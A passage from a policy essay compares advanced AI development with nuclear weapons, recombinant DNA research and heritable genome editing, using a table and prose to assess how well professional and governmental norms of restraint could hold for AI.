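| | Using nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable genome editing | Advanced AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the norm | Usually modest, since other weapons can do most jobs | A short lead in research | Small for most parents, who can screen embryos instead | Potentially enormous |
| Visibility | Impossible to hide | Experiments private, results published | Easy to hide, unless the scientist wants credit | Releases public, training mostly private |
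| Capable actors | Nine states | A small but growing number of laboratories | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | About a dozen leading developers |
| Government backing | Strong against use by others, but nuclear states keep the option | Funding rules followed in 1976 | Prohibited in most countries with a policy | Some reporting laws, mostly voluntary limits on development |

AI compares worst on how much there is to gain from breaking the norm. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter might have published first, whereas a developer that ignores a pause might win much of a market in which investors value single companies at more than a trillion dollars, and its government might gain a military advantage. Stigma has worked best against things that few people badly wanted, such as biological weapons and, for countries at peace, landmines.

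Everyone can see when a company releases a model, so a norm against releasing certain kinds could work with little inspection. Outsiders can't easily see training or internal use, so a norm about those needs embedded evaluators or something similar. He Jiankui revealed his work because he wanted recognition, but a company that uses a secret model to speed up its own research has good reason not to disclose it.

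AI's main advantage is that it has few leading developers. A dozen companies can watch each other more easily than thousands of fertility clinics can. But as methods improve, more developers can reach any given level of ability, and open-weight models spread that ability further.

Professional disapproval also deters people less in AI than in medicine or academic biology. Cline depended on federal grants and He Jiankui on a university post, while an AI engineer has no licence to lose and can usually find another employer. Engineers can still refuse to work for a careless company, which matters while skilled people are scarce, but their refusal will matter less as AI becomes able to do more of their work.

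Government support for restraint is uneven and may be hardest to get where it matters most. China imprisoned He Jiankui, whose work had embarrassed it and offered no strategic benefit. A government would be much less likely to punish an AI developer whose violation put the country ahead.
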